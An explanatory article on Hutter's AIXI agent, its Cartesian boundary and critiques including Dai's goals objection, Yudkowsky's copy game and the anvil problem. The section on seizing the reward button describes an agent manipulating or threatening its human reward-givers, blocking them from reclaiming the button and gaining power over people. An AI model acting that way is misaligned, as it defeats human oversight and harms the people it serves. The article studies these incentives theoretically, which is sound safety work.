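# From AIXI's Cartesian Boundary to Embedded Agency

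## AIXI and the line it draws between agent and world

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which dates from the 1960s, with sequential decision theory, which prescribes actions for an agent that already knows how its environment behaves. AIXI learns any environment that a computer program could generate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but researchers use it as a standard for measuring real systems. The field that studies AIXI and its variants is called universal AI.

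The model also assumes that the agent is not part of the world it acts on, although every actual machine is. AIXI sends actions into the world and gets observations and rewards back. From 2002 on, critics argued that this separation makes AIXI a misleading ideal for physical agents. Their search for something better grew into the study of embedded agency, which concerns agents that are physical parts of the environments they model and change. Much of the dispute depends on details of AIXI's definition.

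### The loop of actions and percepts

The agent and environment take turns. In cycle *k*, the agent outputs an action *a*ₖ, such as a limb movement. The environment then returns a percept consisting of an observation *o*ₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. This repeats until the agent's lifetime of *m* cycles is over. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. Rewards can be rare. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of chess, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

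*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) represents the agent's policy and the environment as two Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. The machines share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts, and each also has a work tape that the other cannot access. The two sides are symmetric except for reward. Hutter gave a practical reason for this exception, which was that humans will eventually be the environment and want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong.

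If the agent knew the environment's true probabilities, which Hutter writes as μ, the best policy would be the one with the highest expected total reward. Hutter considered this part of the theory unremarkable. The problem is hard when μ is unknown, as it usually is.

### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's answer was to consider every program at once. Take a universal Turing machine *U*, a machine that can run any program, and fill its input tape with coin flips. The flips spell out one particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so a given 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 trials and a given 11-bit program half as often. The prior probability of a string of data *x* is the chance that the machine's output begins with *x*:

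$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the programs *p* whose output starts with *x* (the star stands for any continuation), and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by dropping the programs that contradict the data so far and taking a weighted average of the predictions of the rest. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence, as Epicurus advised, and favors the simple ones, as Ockham did.

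The method learns quickly. If a computable distribution μ generates a sequence of bits, the sum of the expected squared prediction errors over all time is at most ½ ln 2 · *K*(μ) plus a constant. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program for it. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 347 plus the constant, however long the sequence runs, so the errors must shrink toward zero. Hutter regarded sequence prediction as a solved problem, apart from the computation required.

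### AIXI's rule

A predictor only watches, while an agent's choices affect what it sees next. Hutter therefore gave each program a second input, the agent's actions, and let the program stand for a possible environment. In its simplest version the rule for choosing the action in cycle *k* fits on one line:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]$$

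Here *e*ₖ is the whole percept of cycle *k*, made up of *o*ₖ and *r*ₖ. In the last sum, each *q* is a program for a possible environment, with length ℓ(*q*) and weight 2^−ℓ(*q*). The condition under that sum restricts it to programs that, when *U* runs them on the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, output exactly the percepts *e*₁ to *e*ₘ. The percepts up to cycle *k* − 1 have already occurred, and AIXI learns only by excluding programs that get them wrong. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Each Σ before the last one averages over the percepts that might arrive in one cycle, and each "max" picks the best action for that cycle. They alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. The "arg max" returns the action that achieves the highest value.

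Suppose that the history has eliminated all but two programs, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling so that they sum to one. The first environment pays 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". The second pays 0 for "left" and 3 for "right". With one cycle to live, AIXI compares

- left: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- right: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6

and goes left. With two cycles to live, the alternation of sums and maxima starts to matter. Either move reveals which environment is the real one, and AIXI can then take the better action in the second cycle. Going left first is worth 0.8 × (1 + 1) + 0.2 × (0 + 3) = 2.2, and going right first is worth 0.8 × (0 + 1) + 0.2 × (3 + 3) = 2.0. The best plan that ignores the first reward, left both times, is worth only 1.6. AIXI has no separate drive to explore; information counts for as much as it adds to expected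 reward.

AIXI's choice depends on program length. If the second environment had a 4-bit program, the weights would be 2/3 and 1/3, and with one cycle left AIXI would go right, for an expected reward of 1.0 rather than 0.67. Program length depends on the machine *U*, and this dependence later became a serious issue.

### AIXItl

Because AIXI is uncomputable, Hutter also constructed AIXI*tl*, a version that a computer could run in principle. It searches through policies of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* time steps per cycle. Each policy must output an action and an estimate of its future reward. AIXI*tl* admits a policy only if a proof of limited length shows that its estimate never exceeds the true expected reward, so even a good policy is excluded if it lacks such a proof. In every cycle, AIXI*tl* runs all the admitted policies and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.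 This takes on the order of *t* · 2^*l* computation steps per cycle, in addition to a still larger one-time computation to check the proofs. Hutter thought a direct implementation possible for toy environments at best. Like AIXI, AIXI*tl* is outside the environment, since the "true expected reward" in the proofs is an average over AIXI's own mixture of environments.

### Why AIXI is harder to compute than its environments

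AIXI's hypothesis class is the set of environments to which it gives non-zero weight. In the formal theory, these are the *lower semicomputable* environments, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The program prints estimates that never fall and that converge to the true probability, but nobody can tell how far the current estimate is below it. Solomonoff's prior is also lower semicomputable. To approximate the probability it assigns to a string *x*, one can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight once its output begins with *x*. The total never falls, but a program that has printed nothing so far may still print *x* later, and no general method can rule that out.

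The *limit computable* quantities are one level up. Their estimates may move both up and down but eventually settle, so a program can always give a provisional answer. Anything beyond this level requires a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether a program ever stops.

AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it uses as hypotheses. To predict the next percept, it has to divide one rising estimate by another, and the quotient can rise or fall. It then has to compare the values of actions, and two values that look equal may differ in a digit not yet computed. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that for such reasons AIXI is by default not even limit computable, although Hutter had described it as limit computable in 2012. Part of the problem was an older definition of value for agents with an infinite horizon. In a lower semicomputable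 environment, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may sum to less than one, and the shortfall can be interpreted as a chance that the world ends. The older definition counted only rewards in timelines that never end, so AIXI would reject a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world in favor of a tiny reward in a world that continues but gives no further reward. With a corrected definition, AIXI becomes limit computable if it may choose actions within a small margin of the best.

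Leike and Hutter also proved that AIXI is incomputable for every choice of universal machine. Suppose some program computed AIXI's choices. Then there would be a computable environment that runs a copy of that program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as the copy does, and gives reward 1 in every cycle after the first departure. Because this environment is computable, AIXI assigns it some positive weight *w*. AIXI never departs from its own policy, so it always receives 0, and its estimate of its future reward eventually falls below *w*. But the expected value of departing would be at least *w*, since the environment has predicted every percept correctly and its weight has not shrunk. An agent that maximizes expected reward would therefore have departed, which contradicts the assumption.

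Lower semicomputability does not change this. With finitely many actions, a program that could confirm AIXI's choice from below would also rule out all the others, making AIXI computable, which it is not. Hence no environment in the hypothesis class can contain a full working copy of AIXI, though it can contain imitations, such as a lookup table of AIXI's actions for the first thousand cycles.

### The Cartesian boundary

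AIXI's critics call the division between its two machines the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. In *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines it as a boundary that only sensory information can cross into the agent and only motor output can cross out. For AIXI, this amounts to four assumptions.

- The channels are fixed. In each cycle one action leaves and one percept arrives, both from sets that the designer chose in advance. The environment cannot read the agent's work tape or write on it.
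- Nothing outside alters how the agent chooses. Percepts change what AIXI has learned, and so what it does, but the rule that leads from histories to actions stays the same for life. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a psychedelic mushroom, which changes a person's thinking itself and not only what the person sees. Another is an anvil on the agent's head, from which the anvil problem, the charge that AIXI would destroy its own hardware, takes its name.
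- The agent is not among its own hypotheses. Every program *q* takes the actions as an input and computes what the world does in response. None of them explains where the actions come from. A world that computes AIXI would in any case be too hard to compute for the hypothesis class, so such a world fails realizability, the condition that the true environment lies in that class.
- Goals arrive as reward through the channel. The number *r*ₖ is a part of the percept, and AIXI maximizes the sum of these numbers. Other Cartesian agents might have other goals, but AIXI's formula has no term for a state of the world that leaves no trace in the reward.

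Wyeth and Hutter accept this description in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calling the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist. They repeat a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a central text on the critics' side, likewise treats AIXI as a good theoretical model of an agent outside its world. By contrast, Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Cartesian agent* calls a human being a naturalistic agent, a collection of atoms that do not differ in kind from the atoms outside it. Hutter's early papers describe AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but there the word means that AIXI is connected to the environment.

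### What Hutter claimed, and the limits he named

The first report offered "strong arguments", though no theorem, that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, argued that it behaves optimally in any computable environment. By 2003 the main claim was more cautious: "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", meaning that no other program solves or learns tasks in significantly fewer cycles. Hutter had proved weaker results. He showed that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth along the history it produces, and that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In 2012 Hutter called the theory sound and complete and described AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation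 marks are his). By then, a scaled-down approximation had learned Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

Hutter named AIXI's uncomputability as its major drawback in the first abstract. He also showed with a small example that no agent can do well in every world. In one world, a first action of "left" leads to reward 1 forever and "right" to reward 0 forever. In another, the rewards are reversed. Any agent that does not know which world it is in, including AIXI, will get reward 0 forever in one of them. Bounds like those for sequence prediction are therefore impossible for agents in general, and in 2012 Hutter still wanted stronger results than he had.

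Hutter wrote in 2003 that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, with too little time to learn how to look after itself, so it cannot start from scratch. In 2012 he imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain and concluded that it would need a guiding teacher at first, or it would "simply run out of battery". He also expected that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the humans who reward it, and he left open whether AIXI has a model of itself that includes parts of its own algorithm. Hutter recognized that physical agents can die, but he looked for the remedy in innate skills and a protected period of early learning, and he continued to model the agent and its environment as two separate machines.

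### Bad universal priors

The optimality claims also have a problem unrelated to the boundary. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examined how much AIXI depends on the choice of universal machine *U*, which fixes the length of every program. In sequence prediction, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. They proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

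Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy, even one that does nothing. It puts nearly all of its weight on an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Every other environment keeps some weight, so the prior is still universal. While the agent follows the policy, this environment predicts the same percepts as the usual mixture, so no observation can count against it. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

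AIXI can also do badly on the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed, which is the average reward over all environments, weighted by the prior. For a suitable machine, its score comes arbitrarily close to the minimum. Pareto optimality is trivial because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any rival policy, some environment rewards the original policy and punishes the rival at the first point where they differ. Leike and Hutter concluded that no optimality result for AIXI remains that is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of machine. They attributed the problem to a lack of exploration. Adding exploration helps, but to obtain the one guarantee still available, an agent must take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward.

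These results all hold for an agent that stands outside its world, as AIXI's definition requires, so a better prior would not change the boundary between agent and world. Despite the results, Leike and Hutter allowed that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, and the description of Hutter, Quarel and Catt's 2024 textbook calls it the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior.

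## The first objections, 2002 and 2003: outside goals and unrecognized copies

On April 24, 2002, Hutter invited members of the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist, to discuss AIXI. He thought AIXI would suit them because it assumes only that the environment comes from some computable probability distribution, which the agent doesn't need to know. Wei Dai, the computer engineer who had founded the list, replied the next day with an objection about the agent's goals. In February 2003, on another mailing list, Yudkowsky objected that AIXI*tl*, the computable variant, would fail to recognize a copy of itself. Neither objection depends on how much computation AIXI needs.

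### Goals in the environment program

People who build an agent presumably want it to do more than collect rewards. In *Re: decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) observed that Hutter's model puts the agent's real goals into the environment program, which has to judge the agent's decisions and issue the rewards. If that program is less intelligent than the agent, the agent can exploit its mistakes and earn reward without accomplishing anything. For example, if a program scores a cleaning robot by the dirt visible to a camera, covering the camera earns as much reward as cleaning. Dai's own example was drug abuse. Assuming that the judging program is smart enough to resist would mean, in Dai's words, that "we've just moved the problem around". Someone would first have to build a judge as intelligent as the agent, with the right goals already in it.

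Dai also noted that people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. If two actions lead to the same rewards until the end of AIXI's life, but one saves a city a century later and the other lets it burn, AIXI has no reason to prefer the first.

Dai wanted the agent to do the evaluation instead of the environment, and wanted goals to be able to refer to the environment's internal state. The next step would be to find a universal algorithm for pursuing any such set of goals and prove that it is close to optimal. Dai expected this to be very difficult because there was little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs. Solomonoff's method compares programs by their length and output. Two programs can print the same percepts through entirely different internal steps, and the method provides no way to find the city in either program's memory.

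Years later, Dai said that Hutter had not responded. By then, Dai had turned the objection into a distinction between two kinds of utility functions, which assign values to outcomes. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, one kind depends on the agent's perceptions, as AIXI's does, and the other depends on the state of the world. Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* calls AIXI's indifference to anything beyond its perceptions "preference solipsism".

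### Would AIXI seize its own reward?

An agent that exploits its judge might also take over the reward channel. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. If a person rewards AIXI by pressing a button, AIXI can get more reward by controlling the button than by doing what the person wants. It then has a reason to stop anyone from taking the button back. One speaker later imagined AIXI getting rid of all the humans and putting a brick on the button to keep it pressed.

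Hutter regarded the manipulation of human teachers as a general sociological problem that any successful AI would cause. A critic replied that pure reward-seekers would cause it, which is a reason not to build them. Hutter allowed that if there were no humans to manipulate, for instance where the rewards serve the agent's survival, AIXI might tamper with its reward signal directly. But he thought it would probably resist, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the catastrophic long-term consequences. After a talk in 2010 he claimed he could prove this for some cases, but not all.

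The comparison with drugs works only if tampering does lasting damage. Suppose AIXI has 1,000 cycles left, the maximum reward is 1 per cycle, and honest work earns 0.6 per cycle, or 600 in total. Seizing the button takes 10 cycles without reward and then yields 1 per cycle, for a total of 990. If the tampering also wrecked the agent after cycle 500, the total would be 490, and honest work would be better. Hutter's argument covers this case, but AIXI would then have a strong incentive to find a way to tamper without doing damage.

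In 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* formalized the problem with a "delusion box", which lets an AIXI-like agent change its own inputs as it likes. Hutter's later position was much less reassuring than the comparison with drugs. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, gives an agent a dangerous incentive to gain arbitrary power so that it can intervene in its own reward. They reviewed the arguments that AIXI would seek such power, including power over people.

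### The challenge on the AGI list

In January 2003 Hutter described AIXI*tl* as "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with the same limits on time and program length. The next month Yudkowsky disputed this on the AGI (artificial general intelligence) mailing list. He claimed that humans can easily solve some physically realizable problems for maximum reward, but that AIXI cannot solve them even in principle. He promised an intuitively fair example that would resemble important real situations and measure success strictly by reward. The human in the example would be simulated and would fit within AIXI*tl*'s limits.

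Shane Legg, who later became Hutter's doctoral student and a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, tried to guess the example. He suggested rewarding the agent for correctly judging mathematical statements, including some like Kurt Gödel's, which is true but has no proof within a given formal system. Legg suspected that this was too close to the views of Roger Penrose, who had argued from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no machine can.

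Yudkowsky had something different in mind and thought that AIXI*tl* would do well at Legg's task. Gödel's theorem shows that *if* the system is consistent, then the statement is true and has no proof in the system, and the system can prove that conditional. People believe by induction that mathematics is consistent, because nobody has yet found a contradiction, and AIXI*tl* can do induction too. After some punishment for wrong answers it would find a better rule, and Yudkowsky expected it to far outperform humans within the same limits.

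Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, answered the general claim with "I don't see this, nor do I believe it". Yudkowsky replied that he had noticed the flaw as soon as he looked at the formalism. He said AIXI's decision process could not handle "Golden correlations", a concept he had explained to only two other people. Goertzel did not attempt a refutation, saying he had not thought very hard about AIXI and had no time to do so that week.

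Much of their exchange was about whether programmers can teach an AI morality through feedback, a question closer to Dai's objection. Yudkowsky argued that an entirely selfish AI would behave well for as long as it depended on its programmers, who would take this as a sign that the teaching was working. He valued AIXI as "an acid test of your intuitions" on such questions because it is completely defined, so nobody can defend it by promising future features. Goertzel granted that AI morality is a deep and nonobvious problem, but he did not accept that it had no significant chance of going right by accident.

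Hutter has posted excerpts from the list on his website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. The writers praise the theory and disagree about how much computing power implementing it would take. They raise neither Dai's objection nor Yudkowsky's.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Yudkowsky stated his example in a message titled "Breaking AIXI-tl". Each contestant has to cooperate with an exact copy of itself, which a human can do and AIXI*tl* supposedly cannot. The simplest version is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered this game in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave it its name, as Hofstadter (1983) recounts in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. The two players choose at the same time, without communicating, and common payoffs are:

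| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | agent 0, copy 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, copy 0 | 1 each |

Suppose that the agent treats the copy's move as independent of its own and thinks that the copy will cooperate with probability *p*. It then compares

- cooperating: 3*p*
- defecting: 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is, so the agent defects. The copy does the same calculation and also defects, so each gets 1. Even an agent certain that its copy would cooperate would defect, expecting 5 but getting 1.

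A person who knows that the other player is an exact copy can reason that both will make the same choice. Both then get either 3 or 1, so cooperating is better. This reasoning doesn't depend on sympathy. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky later replaced the other player with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and that feels neither pleasure nor pain, which didn't change the logic of the game.

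Yudkowsky called the principle behind this reasoning the Golden Law. He wrote in *Re: Status of Superrationality* (2003) that identical or sufficiently similar decision processes produce identical or correlated outputs, however far apart they run. An agent should therefore choose as if it controlled the output of the computation it shares with its copies, not only its own body's behavior. The payoffs determine how similar the players must be. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

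AIXI*tl* cannot follow the person's reasoning, because it cannot represent its copy in full. Its own running time exceeds the limit on the programs it considers by a factor of about 2^*l*, which is about 10³⁰ for *l* = 100. AIXI's hypothesis class likewise does not include a full copy of AIXI. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger concludes that if two physically identical agents of this type met, neither could directly infer anything about its own computations from its twin's.

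AIXI does not necessarily defect. Its hypotheses take the agent's action as an input, and one short program sets the other player's move equal to that action. This program wrongly makes the action the cause of the copy's move, but it gets the payoffs right. Suppose that AIXI gives this program weight *w* and the remaining weight to a program in which the other player always defects. In a single game, the expected payoff is 3*w* for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so AIXI cooperates if *w* is above 1/3.

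Repetition makes cooperation easier. In a series of *N* games, trying cooperation once lowers the total payoff by 1 if the other player always defects, but raises it by 2 per game if the moves match. The trial is worthwhile if *w* is above 1/(2*N* + 1), which is about 0.005 for 100 games, and both copies would try it at the same time and see it succeed. The objection is therefore strongest for a single game. A human can infer that the moves will match because the other player is a copy, whereas AIXI depends on the weight its prior and past percepts give to matching moves.

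People also disagreed about whether cooperation is rational here. Hofstadter had called this kind of cooperation "superrationality", and Dai remarked on the AGI list that game theorists did not generally accept it. In May 2003, on a different list, Hal Finney added that the consensus among game theorists was that cooperating is irrational even though it leads to a greater payoff, as is the corresponding choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has predicted the player's choice. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he disagreed with the consensus and said that game theory had not caught up yet. He found the structure of superrationality in Dai's own decision rule, which compares the state of the multiverse given each choice.

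### Is the game a fair test?

In 2011 a critic complained that Yudkowsky was grading minds on cherry-picked games. The critic argued that for every game that rewards a feature such as recognizing one's copy, there are others in which the feature is useless or even looks like a defect. A defender answered that the prisoner's dilemma is more or less the standard introduction to problems of cooperation, and that a decision theory has to deal with critical edge cases.

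The critic was right that a few games cannot rank agents overall, and one can always design an environment that punishes a particular agent. But Yudkowsky's game does not single out AIXI*tl*, since every contestant plays against its own copy. Hutter had claimed that AIXI*tl* was superior to every agent within the same limits, so a single fair counterexample would be enough to refute the claim.

Hutter's claim, however, compares agents in the same environment, which he defines as responding only to the agent's actions. In the copy game, the human plays against a human and AIXI*tl* plays against another AIXI*tl*, so they face different environments and the claim does not cover the comparison. A defender of AIXI*tl* can therefore keep the theorem, but it then gives no guarantee in a world where someone can copy the agent's program, which is easy to do.

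Solving one of the two problems would not solve the other. An agent with goals about the world instead of a reward signal might still treat its copy's move as independent of its own and defect, and an agent that cooperated with its copies might still seize the reward button, perhaps with their help. Dai's objection leads to the later work on goals that refer to the world and on agents that tamper with their rewards. Yudkowsky's leads to research on programs that can read each other's source code and to new decision theories, among them updateless decision theory, which Dai began to develop in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Earlier methods had produced cooperation only between identical or nearly identical programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, showed that programs can also cooperate in a single game without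 being copies of each other.

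## The anvil problem: would AIXI destroy its own hardware?

The anvil problem concerns a single agent and its own hardware. Suppose someone builds a computer powerful enough to run AIXI, or a very good approximation of it, and connects it to a camera and a robot arm. The computer is an ordinary object within the arm's reach. The question is whether AIXI would protect it.

In the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, Fox traces the argument that AIXI would destroy its own hardware to a comment Yudkowsky left under the blog post "Qualitatively Confused" on March 15, 2008. Another reader had remarked that with enough computing time, AIXI*tl* would give us a working AI. Yudkowsky replied that both AIXI and AIXI*tl* would at some point drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens", to test some hypothesis that predicts a reward for it. In his view, neither agent can conceive of an outside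 event that changes how it computes.

Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox gave a milder version in a 2012 book chapter, in which AIXI would not care if an anvil were about to fall on it. They noted that AIXI's definition assumes the agent will go on choosing the best action up to its horizon, even after its hardware is predictably destroyed. Bensinger worked the argument out at length in the 2014 dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, where "Rob" speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and "Xia" is a fictional defender of AIXI.

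### The argument in steps

- No environment program describes an outside event that alters the computation behind AIXI's actions.
- The programs predict percepts. AIXI therefore asks what it will see and earn after the anvil lands, and has no way to consider a world that no longer contains it.
- Even if some programs do stop producing percepts, shorter programs fit the same history and continue, and AIXI gives the shorter ones more weight.
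- AIXI tries an unfamiliar action whenever it expects the attempt to pay. Since it does not expect to die, one of these attempts will eventually destroy its hardware.

### Can AIXI represent damage to itself?

Three anonymous AIXI specialists commented on Bensinger's arguments in 2014, and one replied in detail. In that specialist's example, if we change any environment so that the action that used to move the left arm moves the right arm from cycle 718 on, we get another environment in AIXI's hypothesis class. AIXI would believe it had chosen the left arm and would see the right arm move. The class also covers any other interference that a program can describe, including the extreme case in which AIXI's actions have no effect on the world after the anvil falls.

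AIXI can therefore represent a loss of control, although not as damage to its own reasoning. Readers of *The Problem with AIXI* argued about whether this is enough to make it protect its hardware. One imagined that AIXI discovers a computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. AIXI makes a trivial change to BRAIN, sees its own effects on the world change, and concludes that it acts only through BRAIN. Bensinger found this scenario reasonable but said that AIXI would always see BRAIN as only a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and that people experiment more carefully on themselves than on a useful toy. The reader answered that without BRAIN, AIXI's outputs could no longer affect its inputs, which seemed reason enough to be careful.

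Someone who steers an irreplaceable robot from a distance has good reason to protect it, whatever they believe about their own mind. Wyeth has similarly argued that an approximation of AIXI might conclude that a certain piece of hardware runs a program that pursues the agent's own reward, and defend that hardware as it would an ally.

But the agent has to know that the robot is irreplaceable. Rob suggests that AIXI might learn that its clumsy body limits what it can lift, and then expect to lift heavier things by telepathy once the body is gone. Rob compares this to the belief that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction frees it.

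Experience with smaller losses could correct such a belief. Another reader imagined one AIXI agent running on several machines in different cities, with shared data. When one machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. After a few such losses, the agent should be able to predict by ordinary induction what would happen if it destroyed them all. An agent with a single computer cannot learn from losing whole machines, although it can do minor damage first.

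### Silence and the end of percepts

The specialist also denied that death needs special treatment. The specialist saw no real distinction between receiving no more observations and receiving the observation "black" forever with a fixed reward, which can be the worst possible. AIXI's hypothesis class includes programs that print this observation and reward forever after an anvil strike. An agent that cares only about reward has the same reason to avoid either outcome.

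The claim that AIXI cannot represent an end to its experience is wrong, at least for current definitions. Wyeth, commenting on *The Problem with AIXI*, pointed out that some of AIXI's programs can fall into an endless loop and never produce another percept. Under Leike and Hutter's corrected definition of value, the rewards before that point still count.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. It proves that an agent values this kind of death exactly as it would value a permanent state with reward 0. Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's behavior, but here it can change whether the agent seeks death. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards range from 0 to 1, but seeks it if they range from −1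 to 0.

The missing probability may not represent a chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) said they knew of no strong arguments that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops printing may just have no more predictions to make. They therefore proposed treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and considered an agent that assumes the worst. If the worst possible reward is 0, this agent behaves just like one that treats the missing probability as a chance of death.

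The two interpretations can also lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses in every cycle between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, but each time it tries for 2, there is a 50% chance that the percepts end before the reward arrives. A reward in cycle *t* counts for 2^−*t* of its face value. Always taking 1 is worth 1 in total. If the agent interprets the end as death, always trying for 2 is worth only 2/3, so it takes 1. If it interprets the end as ignorance, it assumes that it will go on receiving the smallest reward in the game, which is 1. That adds 2/3 to the value of always trying for 2, bringing it to 4/3, so the agent tries for 2.

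### Does simplicity favor survival?

Bensinger's case depends most on program length. Xia proposes adding a third symbol, DEATH, to the zeros and ones that programs print, and deleting every program that prints anything else after DEATH. Rob replies that this would make death possible but not probable. A program that prints the whole history so far and then DEATH forever is longer than some program that prints the same history and then more of the same. To an agent that has seen only zeros and ones, DEATH is as unexpected as the word "pineapple" at the end of a series of numbers. Rob compares the agent to someone who has been burned and cut by a toaster all morning and must now estimate the probability that the next attempt at toast will end the universe.

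Xia offers a counterexample. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor should expect 2 and then perhaps zeros forever. Rob grants this but doubts that the history of an agent standing on a cliff would look so orderly, because every run of zeros in it has ended in a one and every punishment has eventually stopped.

A statistician who commented on *The Problem with AIXI* had the opposite intuition. The statistician argued that, after long experience, AIXI's best programs will be models of physics, which applies to AIXI's computer as much as to anything else. A program that predicts AIXI will still see the laboratory after its computer is destroyed needs an exception for that one object, which makes the program longer. Another commenter objected that every program already has to single out the computer, because AIXI's percepts come from there. The statistician answered that this was a different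 kind of special treatment, which AIXI can learn and which agrees with physics.

Suppose a program simulates the room and reads the percepts from the camera's memory chip. Once the anvil has crushed the chip, the same rule yields a constant or noise. To get a clear picture of the laboratory, the program would need a second rule for where to look. This favors the statistician on observations. The argument is weaker for reward, because a crushed chip might by chance produce the code for a high reward.

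AIXI's own survival also distorts its evidence. Martin and colleagues compared a risky environment with a twin that is identical except that the agent never dies in it. Every cycle that AIXI survives counts in favor of the safe twin, and the only event that would count against it is AIXI's death, from which AIXI cannot learn. If the risky environment kills the agent with probability 1/10 per cycle and both environments start with equal weight, the risky one's weight falls from 50 to 11 percent after 20 cycles of survival, and to about half a percent after 50. In the long run, AIXI becomes certain that it will survive the actions it actually takes, however dangerous they are.

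This does not apply to actions that AIXI avoids. If an agent can either act safely or jump off a cliff, and it never jumps, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe, so its original estimate of the danger doesn't change. An agent becomes overconfident by taking risks and surviving them, and a single anvil strike gives it no opportunity to do that.

Nor does AIXI have to think death likely in order to avoid it. Suppose that it has 1,000 cycles left and earns 0.6 per cycle, or 600 in total. Let *w* be the weight of the programs in which the anvil ends all reward, and *v* the weight of those in which it raises the reward to 1 per cycle, for a total of 1,000. In the remaining programs nothing changes. AIXI then compares

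- leaving the anvil alone: 600
- dropping it: 600 + 400*v* − 600*w*

AIXI drops the anvil only if *v* is more than 1.5 times *w*. Even if *w* is only one in a billion, AIXI does not drop the anvil as long as *v* is no larger than *w*. The programs Bensinger shows to be short, in which life goes on, don't affect the choice. To complete the argument, a critic would have to show that programs with a jackpot under the anvil outweigh programs with a disaster, and nobody has done so.

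### Mistakes that any learner can make

AIXI might still destroy itself through ignorance. The specialist granted this but said that the risk applies to any learning agent, including humans, and has nothing to do with knowing one's own algorithm. Learning by trial and error is dangerous wherever some errors are permanent. Yudkowsky's comment had also complained that AIXI's mathematics assumes the agent can always recover what it has lost. Someone in the same discussion replied that people could still run AIXI*tl* in a world where some losses are permanent, but the optimality results would no longer apply.

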